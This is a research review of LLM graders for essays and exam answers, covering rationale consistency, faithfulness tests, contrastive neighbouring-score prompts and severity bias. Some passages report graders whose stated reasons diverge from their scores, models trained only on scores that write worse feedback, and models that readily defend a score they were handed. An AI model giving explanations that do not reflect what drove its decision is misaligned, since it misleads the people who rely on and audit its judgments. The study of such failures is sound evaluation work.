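In one case, a user wanted short adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred the second answer and gave four reasons:

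- The first answer omitted the game's name.
- It used hashtags.
- It exceeded the character limit.
- The second answer had a fault too, because it left out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, for a consistency of 0.75. o3-mini gave none of them and scored 0. One of its reasons was that the second answer labelled its adverts "Under 100 Characters". The label was there, so this reason would have passed a quotation check, but o3-mini hadn't counted the characters.

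The best of 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3 and o3-mini chose the expert's preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower, a difference that is not visible from accuracy alone. Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real aims, but the experiment doesn't show that o3-mini was hiding anything.

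The measure counts how many of the expert's reasons the model found, so extra reasons don't lower it, even if they are false. If the model may list only five reasons and the expert gave seven, the maximum is 5/7, or about 0.71. The measure also gives no credit for a good reason that the expert didn't mention. The 0.4 would be easier to interpret next to a figure for how well two experts' reasons match.

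These were choices between two answers rather than scores on a scale. A version for neighbouring scores would need human raters to explain why each essay wasn't one score higher or lower, and such explanations are scarce. Jin and colleagues collected teacher feedback from the official ASAP materials and kept 50 comments after discarding those that were very brief, covered too few traits or repeated the scoring guidelines without evidence from the essay.

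### Finding the error and misjudging its cost

A grader can notice what the expert noticed and still give the wrong score. Mao and colleagues collected 224 exam answers to 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Of the four LLMs they tested, the most accurate gave the expert's exact score 37.9% of the time and was at least two points off on 26.3% of answers. A second human grader, who marked 50 of the answers without seeing the first scores, gave the same score on 82% of them and was never two points off.

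Mao and colleagues published four of Gemini 3 Pro's worst cases, and in two of them the model had identified the student's main mistake. In one of these, the student had to simplify a trigonometric function and replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x*, which equals sin 2*x*, with 2 sin 2*x*. Gemini called this a "Major Error", then gave credit for later steps that were logical but used the wrong function. It gave the answer 11 out of 14, and the expert gave it 2.

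In the other case, the student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before concluding that it was geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini's rationale included both problems, but Gemini deducted only one point for the missing proof. It gave the response a score of 10, and the expert gave it a 5.

In both cases, Gemini's description of the student's mistake was accurate, and an auditor might well have accepted that the explanation fitted the score. The disagreement was over how many points to deduct for the mistake. This was also the most common problem in the 64 answers where Gemini's score was off by at least two points, accounting for 26 of them. The four published cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often a grader identifies the main error but still scores too high.

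A contrastive rationale should make this kind of error easier to see, because the grader has to explain why the mistake deserves that large a deduction and no larger. But comparing an 11 with a 10 and a 12 would not have raised the possibility of a 2. Mao and colleagues also tried telling Gemini to verify the answer before scoring it, but the share of scores at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

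### Did the stated reasons affect the score?

Jin and colleagues label some of their checks "faithfulness", meaning accuracy about the essay. In research on explanations, the word usually means that a rationale reports what actually determined the decision. To test this, researchers have to change something and see whether the score changes.

People's explanations may be unfaithful too. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) analysed 400 gradings of 100 stories by ten human tutors. The tutors gave marks on ten criteria, for a total out of 40, and highlighted passages as evidence for each criterion. The researchers calculated how much of each total the tutor had supported with evidence, then repeated the calculation with parts of the record removed. Removing a central criterion, such as description or character, lowered the result by about 25% on average, while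 removing highlighted passages hardly changed it.

Much of this result comes from the formula that Talsania and colleagues use. For each criterion, it gives every highlighted passage the same value, the tutor's mark divided by the maximum, and averages those values. If a tutor gives 3 out of 4 for description and highlights two passages, the average is (0.75 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Deleting one passage leaves the average at 0.75, and it changes only when both are deleted, falling to zero. Tutors may also choose passages to justify a judgment they have already made, as Talsania and colleagues suggest.

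The tutors' original scores also stayed fixed, and the researchers warn that their tests don't show what caused those scores. To test causation, tutors would have to grade an essay again with the highlighted passage removed. This is easier with a model, which can grade the edited essay with no memory of the original.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, ran such a test on transcripts of mathematics lessons, which experts had rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. They found the sentences behind a score in two ways. For small models trained on the ratings, they used Shapley values, which divide a score among the sentences by averaging how much each one changes it when added to different combinations of the others. For LLMs, they prompted the model to list the ten sentences that mattered most. They then deleted the chosen sentences one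 at a time and had the same model rescore the transcript.

This table shows how far the average score fell after ten deletions, calculated from the published average per deletion. A negative number means the score rose.

| Model | How the sentences were chosen | Chosen sentences deleted | Random sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | Shapley values | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | Shapley values | 0.22 | 0.08 |
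| DeBERTaV3 large | Shapley values | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model's own list | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model's own list | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The model's own list | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are more faithful than LLM rationales, but the table doesn't clearly support this. The largest fall came from an LLM's own list, and the average fall across all 17 models was 0.18 points for Shapley values and 0.17 for the LLMs' lists. Exchanging the lists gave better evidence. Deleting the sentences the LLMs chose moved the small models' scores much less than deleting those with the highest Shapley values, while deleting the top Shapley sentence often shifted an LLM's score immediately.

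Even that evidence has limits. Bueno and colleagues calculated Shapley values only for the small models, and the best of these was no more accurate than a program that gave every lesson the same rating. The LLMs picked sentence numbers and wrote no reasons, so the experiment didn't test written rationales. The averages can also hide real effects, because deleting a strength should lower a score and deleting a weakness should raise it, and these changes can cancel out.

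A contrastive rationale would allow a more precise version of this test, because it separates the evidence against the lower score from the evidence against the higher one. Deleting the first kind should lower the score, and deleting the second should raise it. A researcher could count how often the score moved in the predicted direction for each kind of deletion.

Rewriting a response can test qualities that no single sentence contains. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to reward models, which score chatbot answers during training and usually give no reasons. For each pair of answers to the same question, an LLM made the answer the reward model preferred worse, or the other one better, on one of 15 attributes, such as clarity or harmlessness. The LLM first identified the words relevant to that attribute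 and then focused its edits on them, to keep the rest of the answer unchanged.

An edit that flips the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. In Jiang and colleagues' illustration, the preferred advice for a chemistry exam is to revise bonding types and practise with a friend. Making the advice vaguer lowers its reward, but the model still prefers it. Changing "practise with" to "copy from" flips the preference. These explanations are contrastive in a different sense from a rationale for a 4 rather than a 3, because researchers find the reasons by experiment instead of having the grader write them. The main risk is that an edit meant to change one attribute also changes another, such as length.

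### When training rewards only the score

When Jin and colleagues rewarded their model only for accurate scores, its feedback got worse as its scoring improved. On the first ASAP task, QWK rose from 0.052, barely better than chance, to above 0.83. The share of checklist items that the feedback passed rose from 0.640 to 0.702, then fell to 0.433.

They also trained a version with a reward for the feedback. To save money, they normally had an LLM check and reward the feedback only at every thirtieth training step. If quality was below a threshold, the reward stayed on at every step until quality recovered. The reward was active in 290 of 6,075 steps. On the first task, this model's feedback finished at 0.866, with a similar QWK. The results for all eight tasks show the same pattern:

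| | Before training | Reward for score only | Reward for score and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK, average of eight tasks | – | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Checks passed, 240 essays from all tasks | 0.618 | 0.446 | 0.679 |

The checklist somewhat favours the last model, which was trained on the same items, although a different LLM applied them in the final test. But human evaluators, who used other criteria, agreed with the ranking. They preferred the last model's feedback to the score-only model's in 95.8% of pairs, and preferred even the untrained model's feedback to the score-only model's in 89.2%.

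Two graders can therefore agree equally well with human scores while one gives far worse explanations, so accurate scores are no evidence that the explanations are sound. A good explanation also doesn't show that the grader relied on it, since restoring the quality of the feedback raised QWK by only 0.001.

The experiment doesn't prove that the score-only model ignored its own feedback. Bad feedback can still contain information that the model uses, such as a generally warm or cold tone. Jin and colleagues' suggestion that the model learned to bypass the feedback is plausible but untested. One test would be to replace the feedback with feedback on a different essay just before the model gives its score. If the score stayed the same, the text had little influence. Predicting scores from rationales alone, as Chu and colleagues did with RMTS, shows what information the text contains but not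 whether the model used it.

Wang and colleagues found a similar decline in models that chose between two answers. When they rewarded only correct choices, rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When they also rewarded the models for giving the expert's reasons, that share fell to 0.05% and consistency rose to 0.372. On creative writing, consistency rose only from 0.239 to 0.253.

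Another version rewarded only the reasons, not the choice. The model then began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. So reasons and verdicts can diverge in either direction, and a grader can learn to write the reasons an expert would write without acting on them.

### Repairing the named shortcoming

A contrastive rationale makes a prediction that an ordinary justification doesn't. If an essay is a 4 rather than a 5 because of its spelling, then correcting the spelling should make it a 5. The repair test checks this prediction:

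1. The grader scores the essay and names what keeps it from the next score.
2. An editor fixes that shortcoming and nothing else.
3. The grader scores the new version in a fresh call, without seeing the first score or rationale.
4. The grader also scores a control version, with an edit of similar size to something the rationale didn't mention.

To test the upper boundary for the Seagoing Cowboys essay, the editor would correct the misspellings. To test the lower boundary, the editor would remove the quotation from the source. If the quotation makes the essay a 4 rather than a 3, removing it should lower the score. Grading each version several times would show whether a change in score was larger than the grader's usual variation.

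If the repaired essay rises to a 5 and the control doesn't, the named shortcoming probably held the score down. If the repaired essay stays at 4, the rationale may still be partly right, because the essay may have other faults that each rule out a 5. In that case the rationale was incomplete, and a student who followed its advice would still get a 4. The test works best for faults that an editor can isolate. Spelling is easy to isolate, but reorganising an essay may also make its argument clearer or longer.

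Jiang and colleagues' edits use the same logic, but their 15 attributes come from a fixed list rather than from the grader's stated reason. In a related test by Zhang and colleagues, a judge chose up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight and wrote feedback on an answer. The model that had written the answer then revised it once. Scores from an independent grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. But the model could change any part of the answer, and the study compared the revision with the unrevised answer, so a second attempt without the feedback might also have raised the score.

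None of these studies fixed the one fault that a grader had said kept an essay from the next score. That version of the test is only a proposal, and no results yet show how often graders would pass it.

### Defending a score the grader did not give

The swapped-score test doesn't require editing the essay. After a grader gives an essay a 4, the operator starts a fresh call, tells the model that the score is a 3, and asks for a contrastive rationale. The operator then does the same with a 5 in another fresh call. If all three rationales are equally specific and convincing, the original gives a reader little reason to trust the 4.

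LLMs write fluently about almost anything, so a better measure than fluency alone is whether people or an auditor can identify the grader's original score from the essay and the three rationales. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The operator should also have the model defend the original 4 in a fresh call, so that all three rationales come from the same instruction.

Other experiments have already run parts of this test. Do and colleagues' teacher model generated rationales for two neighbouring scores for the same story, and Ye and colleagues' judge generated arguments for whichever of two answers a hint favoured. Both results suggest that models will readily generate a justification for a score they are given. Neither study measured whether rationales for neighbouring scores were equally convincing, so the full test is also only a proposal.

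The test should start with essays that two human raters scored the same, preferably ones that both considered clear cases, because a good grader should be able to defend either a 3 or a 4 for an essay on the boundary between them. A model told to justify a 3 may simply be following instructions, so the operator could also ask it whether the 3 is right. If the grader accepts a 3, a 4 and a 5 in turn for the same essay, it is not using its rationale to tell those scores apart.

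## Whether contrast brings scores closer to human scores

Jin and colleagues appear to have run the only published experiment that compares grading with and without a contrast between neighbouring scores. Adding the contrast increased agreement with human scores for both models they tested. The gain was small and may have come from higher scores overall rather than from better decisions at the boundaries between scores.

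### The one direct experiment

The two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, are general-purpose LLMs with no special training in essay scoring. Jin and colleagues tested each on the eight ASAP tasks with three prompts: a plain one, ACR, which asks about both neighbouring scores, and ACR-Lower, which asks only about the lower one. These are the QWK values:

| Task (scale) | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, ACR | DeepSeek, ACR-Lower | Qwen, plain | Qwen, ACR | Qwen, ACR-Lower |
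|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2–12) | 0.165 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.275 |
| 2 (1–6) | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.519 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| 3 (0–3) | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.413 | 0.396 | 0.487 | 0.499 |
| 4 (0–3) | 0.608 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.483 | 0.594 | 0.633 |
| 5 (0–4) | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.593 | 0.660 |
| 6 (0–4) | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.724 | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.716 |
| 7 (0–24) | 0.215 | 0.230 | 0.242 | 0.184 | 0.217 | 0.230 |
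| 8 (0–60) | 0.392 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.565 | 0.478 | 0.508 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.462 | 0.471 | 0.446 | 0.473 | 0.506 |

ACR raised the average by 0.032 for DeepSeek and 0.027 for Qwen. ACR-Lower raised it by 0.041 and 0.060.

ACR improved agreement in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Agreement fell slightly for DeepSeek on task 4, and it fell for Qwen on tasks 2 and 8. On task 8, DeepSeek's agreement rose from 0.392 to 0.497, while Qwen's fell from 0.565 to 0.478. That task accounts for about 40% of DeepSeek's total gain from ACR. Without task 8, DeepSeek's average gain would shrink to 0.022 and Qwen's would grow to 0.043.

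DeepSeek's gain on task 8 is also hard to attribute to comparing neighbouring scores, because a single point means little on a scale from 0 to 60. On task 2, whose six-point scale suits such comparisons much better, ACR made almost no difference to either model. Qwen's results fit the theory better, since its largest gains from ACR came on the two tasks with scales from 0 to 3.

Jin and colleagues give no error bars, but Rangel and Davalos provide a rough guide to the likely uncertainty. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, and the 95% confidence interval for its QWK ran from 0.43 to 0.51. When they compared two graders on the same essays, the interval for the difference was about 0.07 wide. A change of 0.01 or 0.02 on a single task could therefore easily be due to chance.

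The averages are steadier because ASAP has almost 13,000 essays. If the models scored all of them with each prompt, the margin of error on an average difference would be roughly 0.01. The gains over the plain prompt are larger than that, but DeepSeek's difference between ACR and ACR-Lower is not. This estimate accounts only for the choice of essays, and a second run or a slightly different prompt could also have changed the results.

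### Better judgment or higher scores?

ACR-Lower, which asks only about the boundary with the next score down, did better than ACR in 14 of the 16 combinations. If ACR works by helping a model tell neighbouring scores apart, asking about both boundaries should have helped more. Other differences between the two prompts could be part of the reason. Jin and colleagues' simpler explanation is that both models scored essays too low with the plain prompt, and asking why an essay deserves more than the next score down directed them to its strengths.

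On this account, at least part of the gain is a correction of severity bias. A grader that raises all its scores can improve its QWK without judging any essay more accurately, as in the earlier example of a grader that was always one point low. The formula for QWK can be rearranged to show how little it takes:

QWK = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of human scores + variance of model scores + gap²)

The covariance measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and the gap is the difference between their averages. Adding the same amount to every score changes only the gap. If both variances were 1 and the model scored one point too low on average, narrowing the gap to 0.89 points would raise QWK from 0.430, DeepSeek's result with the plain prompt, to 0.462, its result with ACR. For Qwen's larger gain from ACR-Lower, the gap would have to narrow to 0.80. The variances and the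 gap are invented, but the example shows that a slight rise in the average score can produce gains of this size.

Other LLMs are severe enough on these essays to make this realistic. Sunkavalli had 11 graders score four of the eight ASAP tasks, and every grader scored below the human raters on every task. The average shortfall was 31% of the scale on task 7, 24% on task 1, 14% on task 2 and 8% on task 8. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the plain prompt's agreement with human scores was also lowest on tasks 7 and 1, at around 0.2, and much higher on tasks 2 and 8. The models were different, and the tasks differ in other ways too, but the similar pattern across tasks suggests that severity causes much of the disagreement.

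Sunkavalli's comparison of model versions isolates the effect more clearly. On the Brazilian essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. It ordered the essays no worse, since its correlation with the human scores was slightly higher (0.53 against 0.51), but its QWK was 0.25, against 0.36 for the older version. That difference in QWK is almost twice the largest average gain from ACR-Lower.

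Contrast may still improve judgment. ACR prompts for both weaknesses and strengths, so it has no obvious tendency to raise scores, yet it improved the average for both models. If contrast only changed severity, the effects of the two questions might be expected to cancel out. But a harsh model may already have listed the weaknesses under the plain prompt, in which case only the question about the lower score would add anything new.

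Qwen's drop in agreement on task 8 doesn't fit the severity account neatly either. If Qwen's scores on that task were already about right, raising them would have reduced agreement. But ACR-Lower should have raised them more than ACR did, and it reduced agreement less.

The severity account therefore explains well why one question beat two. It may also explain why two questions beat none, but this is unproven. Correlations would help to settle this, because a uniform shift leaves them unchanged, but Jin and colleagues report only QWK. The scores of individual essays would help even more, because a model with better judgment should lower some scores that were too high as well as raise some that were too low, while a model that had only become more generous would raise scores that were already correct.

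Testing ACR-Lower with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ASAP 2.0 could also help show how the method works. Rangel and Davalos found that DeepSeek scored those essays 0.28 points too high on average, the most lenient result among their 18 open-weight models. If ACR-Lower works by raising scores, it should make DeepSeek agree less with human raters on ASAP 2.0, whereas if it works by sharpening the comparison, it should help on both datasets. The difference between the datasets also means that an operator can't choose a question based only on which model will do the grading.

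### The missing comparisons

The most useful addition to the experiment would be a prompt that asks only why the essay doesn't deserve a higher score. The two accounts predict opposite results for a harsh grader. If the question makes the model look for weaknesses, the model should become even harsher and agree less with human scores. If the benefit comes from attention to a boundary, asking about the higher score should work about as well as asking about the lower one.

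A second control would have the model write an equally long analysis without mentioning neighbouring scores, because ACR requires some reasoning before the score and any reasoning might have helped. Evidence from other graders makes this less likely. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) compared three ordinary prompts for essay scoring. The model's scores agreed least with human scores when the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning, and most when it included sample essays. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check answers to exam questions at low and medium reasoning effort, and the setting made no difference to accuracy. Longer reasoning evidently does not improve grading by itself, although neither study used Jin and colleagues' models or prompts.

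Testing the severity account also requires comparing ACR-Lower with a one-sentence instruction to score less harshly. If that instruction worked as well, the contrast would be unnecessary. *Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring* (Sanghi, 2026), a small study in a high-school science journal, comes closest to this test. Two models labelled 5,099 passages from student essays as ineffective, adequate or effective. A second version of the prompt told the models that most passages are adequate and to prefer that label when in doubt. It also added a few rules for particular kinds of passage.

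With the labels counted as 0, 1 and 2, DeepSeek-R1 was too harsh by 0.41 points before the advice and by 0.29 after it. Its exact agreement rose from 30% to 58%, but its QWK rose only from 0.154 to 0.182. Qwen2.5-7B had been too lenient. The advice almost removed its bias and raised its exact agreement from 52% to 68%, but its QWK fell from 0.178 to 0.170. Both changes in QWK were within the margin of error. A sentence or two of advice can therefore change a grader's bias considerably. The experiment isn't a clean test of telling a grader to be less severe, because the advice pulled scores towards the middle label instead of simply upwards.

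Rescaling the scores afterwards is another alternative that takes little compute. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score ASAP 2.0 essays with a direct prompt, then used 200 human-scored essays to map its scores onto the human scale. QWK rose from 0.458 to 0.541. That gain of 0.083 is larger than any average gain from ACR or ACR-Lower, though it comes from a different model and set of essays.

Rescaling doesn't always help. It lowered QWK from 0.557 to 0.496 for a method that scores each trait separately. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to fit new boundaries between scores for their best open-weight model, and its QWK fell from 0.604 to 0.538. That model's scores were only 0.10 points too high on average, so there was little bias to remove, and because they were whole numbers, there were few places to put the boundaries.

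Graders as harsh as those on the original ASAP tasks should have more to gain. A simple correction also needs few essays. On the Brazilian exam, Sunkavalli found that a correction based on ten human-scored essays achieved more than three-quarters of the reduction in typical error achieved with 100. Jin and colleagues already had a human score for every essay, so they could run this comparison on their existing results without calling a model again.

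### RULERS and the length of the essay

RULERS also prompts for neighbouring-score contrasts, and its agreement with human scores is much higher. Hong and colleagues report these QWK values for ASAP 2.0:

| Model | Direct prompt | RULERS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.458 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o | 0.443 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.197 | 0.683 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.480 | 0.718 |

They also tested RULERS on essays by learners of English, on summaries and on short texts generated from data. Across the four datasets and four models, it had the highest QWK of the five methods in 14 of 16 cases. The two exceptions were the Llama models on summaries, where the checklist method CheckEval did better.

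The contrasts can't take credit for this, because the boundary checks don't enter the score and Hong and colleagues never removed them on their own. They did remove three other parts of the system in turn, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | QWK on ASAP 2.0 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.708 | 0.006 |
| Without the fixed checklist | 0.677 | 0.045 |
| Without the quotations | 0.683 | 0.041 |
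| Without the rank matching | 0.657 | 0.060 |

Each drop on ASAP 2.0 is smaller than its standard error, so the evidence for these parts comes more from the other three datasets, where every removal also lowered QWK.

With GPT-4o-mini, rescaling alone accounts for 0.083 of the improvement over the direct prompt. Hong and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.166 to the structured grading that precedes it. But RULERS also has the advantage of using essay length in its final step, while the rescaled control used only the direct prompt's score.

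Length could account for a large part of the difference. Rangel and Davalos's word-count formula, also tested on ASAP 2.0, came within 0.020 of RULERS with GPT-4o-mini. A shared reliance on length would also help explain why four models with such different results from the direct prompt all finished between 0.683 and 0.718. To test this, Hong and colleagues would need to add the same information about length to the direct prompt's score before rescaling it. Rangel and Davalos did something similar with the average score of their three best models, and adding length raised its QWK from 0.621 to 0.758 with 100 human-scored essays.

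### When a better prompt only moves the errors

A more detailed prompt can change the kind of mistakes a grader makes without reducing their number. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked their ten models to judge whether an answer to each of 600 difficult exam questions was right, and gave them the correct answer for reference. The shortest prompt contained little more than that instruction, and the longest added rules, a step-by-step procedure and several examples.

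The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, and changing the level of detail in the prompt altered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. It had a much larger effect on the kind of errors the models made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. The longest prompt made the models stricter, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. Nine of the ten models shifted in this direction.

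Most of the reference verdicts came from near-unanimous votes among the models, which probably inflates the accuracy figures. This is less likely to explain the shift towards strictness. In a task with only two verdicts, such a shift brings no overall benefit. On an essay scale, the same kind of shift can raise QWK if the grader was previously too harsh or too lenient, so a gain in QWK alone is weak evidence that a prompt has improved a grader's judgment.

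The same researchers also found that more detailed prompts did improve agreement when models rated how toxic a sentence was, raising Krippendorff's alpha with human ratings from 0.910 to 0.941. Most of the improvement came on a scale from −3 to 3, where models given little guidance tended to overrate toxicity. The extra detail made no difference for sentiment ratings, where agreement was already about 0.96. Contrasting a score with its neighbours might likewise help most where it is unclear what the scores mean, but nobody has tested this.

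Model choice had a larger effect than prompt detail. On answers where almost all the models agreed, some models made only lenient errors and others only strict ones. Jin and colleagues tested only two models, and both graded too strictly, so their results can't show how either question affects a lenient grader.

### Compared with graders trained on scored essays

The best result from a contrastive prompt, Qwen's 0.506 with ACR-Lower, is far below what training achieves on the same tasks. Jin and colleagues list these averages:

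| Grader | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, plain prompt | 0.446 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ACR-Lower | 0.506 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to output only a score | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on scored essays | 0.789 |
| *Rank-Then-Score* | 0.798 |
| Jin and colleagues' own trained grader | 0.803 |

None of the trained graders uses neighbouring-score contrasts. *Rank-Then-Score* compares each essay with reference essays up to 12 times before giving a final score, but the simplest method in the table, which learns to output a number, comes within 0.014 QWK of it. Jin and colleagues' grader has a QWK very close to 0.805, which they cite as an estimate of the highest that a human-like grader could reach on these tasks.

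With Qwen, ACR-Lower closed about 18% of the gap between the plain prompt and the grader trained to output only a score. With DeepSeek, it closed 12%. The two-sided version closed less than a tenth of the gap for either model. Training raised the QWK of one small model, Llama 3 8B, from 0.452 to 0.789. Jin and colleagues suggest that training may also leave little for a contrast to add, but they didn't test ACR on a trained grader.

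Other kinds of careful prompting can match the contrastive prompts. In an earlier study that Jin and colleagues cite, GPT-4 reached an average of 0.474 with a few sample essays in its prompt, about the same as Qwen with ACR. Stahl and colleagues got 0.533 from the much smaller Mistral-7B without any contrast. These studies may have used different subsets of the essays, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the results suggest that the plain prompts in Jin and colleagues' experiment could be improved a lot, and that contrast isn't the only way to do it.

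ACR's advantage is that it needs no human-scored essays, whereas training usually takes hundreds or thousands. ACR-Lower has less of this advantage, because the operator needs some human scores to tell whether the grader is too harsh. Even a few scores make other methods possible. With just 25 human-scored essays, Rangel and Davalos combined the average score of three models with essay length and reached a QWK of 0.716 on ASAP 2.0, against 0.604 for the best of those models alone. When they fitted the combination on six essay topics and applied it to a seventh, the average QWK was about 0.74.

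## Whether contrast makes scores more repeatable

Jin and colleagues measured how closely scores from their contrastive prompts matched human scores. They report QWK and average scores for each prompt, but neither shows how much an essay's score varies between runs. Random variation lowers QWK, so a more consistent grader should agree slightly better with human raters, which could explain part of their gain. A general rise in scores could also have increased QWK, and only repeated runs would separate the two effects.

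Other related experiments varied whether a grader explains itself before scoring, how finely it divides the task, or how the rubric is worded.

### Explaining before choosing

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with and without an explanation before the verdict. Each model saw two answers to a question and chose the better one or declared a tie. It then judged the same pair in the opposite order. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts conflict.

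There were 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so they were close in quality. The hard version is more like choosing between a 3 and a 4. These are some of its inconsistency rates:

| Model | Explanation, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
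| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation, while top models do as well or better without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 models, fits this conclusion because its rate barely changed without an explanation. GPT-4o mini doesn't fit, because it was one of the least consistent models and improved without an explanation. They cite DeepSeek-V3 as a top model, but it ranked only 11th on this measure when it gave explanations.

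Without an explanation, ten of the 13 models became less consistent on the easy pairs, but on the hard pairs only seven did, and the other six became more consistent. Explaining first therefore improved consistency less reliably for close decisions, which are the ones a neighbour contrast is meant to help with.

The experiment also differs from repeated scoring. Swapping the answers tests whether a model favours a position as well as whether it varies at random, and a grader that scores one essay at a time has no positions to favour. In a separate check, Feng and colleagues repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each and estimated that a verdict matches its usual outcome at least 97% of the time. If that holds for every model, random variation explains at most about six points of each rate in the table, and the order of the answers explains the rest.

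### Three graders, 25 points apart

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared different models instead of repeated runs. Three LLM graders judged whether another model's answers met the requirements in its instructions. When the graders went through a whole checklist at once without reasoning, GPT-4o marked 80% of the requirements as met and GPT-5.1 marked 55%. When they took one requirement at a time and reasoned first, their figures ranged from 62% to 74%, which narrowed the gap from 25 points to 12.

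A neighbour contrast also replaces one broad judgment with smaller ones and asks for reasons, so it might narrow the gap between models in the same way. But the fall to 12 points was measured on yes/no judgments, not ordered scores, and resulted from changing two things at once. The figures are also overall pass rates, so the narrower gap shows that the graders became closer in how strict they were, not that they agreed about particular answers. Two graders could each pass 70% of the requirements and disagree about which ones.

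In a separate test, the same changes made graders more accurate. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 63.4% when it graded the whole checklist at once without reasoning. Reasoning alone raised it to 70.4%, grading one requirement at a time raised it to 75.5%, and doing both raised it to 82.2%. This suggests that greater agreement can come with better judgment. However, Pan and colleagues had LLMs decide the reference answers, which matched human judgments in 85% of a sample of 160.

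### Rewording the rubric

RULERS kept a fairly stable QWK when Hong and colleagues reordered or paraphrased the rubric, but they tested the system as a whole, with only one model, GPT-4o-mini. They attribute the stability to the fixed checklist and to the final step, which adjusts scores to the human scale. Another method, which scores traits separately and then adjusts the result without contrasting neighbouring scores, was also stable, but less so.

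QWK can also stay the same when many individual scores change. Suppose human raters give four essays 3, 3, 4 and 4. A grader gives them 3, 4, 4 and 4 with one wording of the rubric, and 3, 3, 3 and 4 with another. QWK is 0.50 both times, but two of the four students get a different score.

### More consensus, but no closer to people

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a clearer rubric makes LLM graders agree more with each other and with human raters. They split each rubric into clauses and found the ones on which five graders disagreed most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human scores.

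On a set of news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5, agreement among the five graders rose from 0.577 to 0.646 (Krippendorff's alpha). Their rank correlation with the experts showed no detectable change (−0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021).

For comparison, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of clauses that they hadn't selected for disagreement. Consensus stayed at about its original level after these edits. The correlation with the experts was 0.516, compared with 0.494 after the targeted edits, a difference that could be due to chance. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, the targeted edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

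The experiment also included repeated runs. This table shows how often two runs of the same grader gave a summary different scores:

| Grader | Original rubric | Clarified rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 5.1% |

The graders agreed more with each other, but the two largest models became less consistent with their own scores. Han and Kim give no margins of error for these rates, and the rates for Opus and Sonnet fell slightly on the other two datasets. Still, an operator who tests only agreement between models could miss that one of them has become less consistent.

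*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same gap between models' agreement with each other and their agreement with humans, though it did not edit any rubrics. It compared three LLMs and Jev, a model that returns probabilities but no text, on seven sets of ordered ratings. On all seven, the four models agreed with each other more than with the human ratings.

On essays by learners of English, the LLMs agreed with each other much more than with the human raters, with an average QWK of 0.38 between LLMs and 0.18 between LLMs and human ratings. The LLMs largely agreed about where the upper levels begin, and the human raters put that boundary much lower. The human raters placed 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of the three LLMs placed more than 4.2% there. Noisy human ratings can also produce such a gap, but the human raters agreed with each other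 better on these essays, with a QWK of 0.50, than on some of the other sets, where their agreement was poor.

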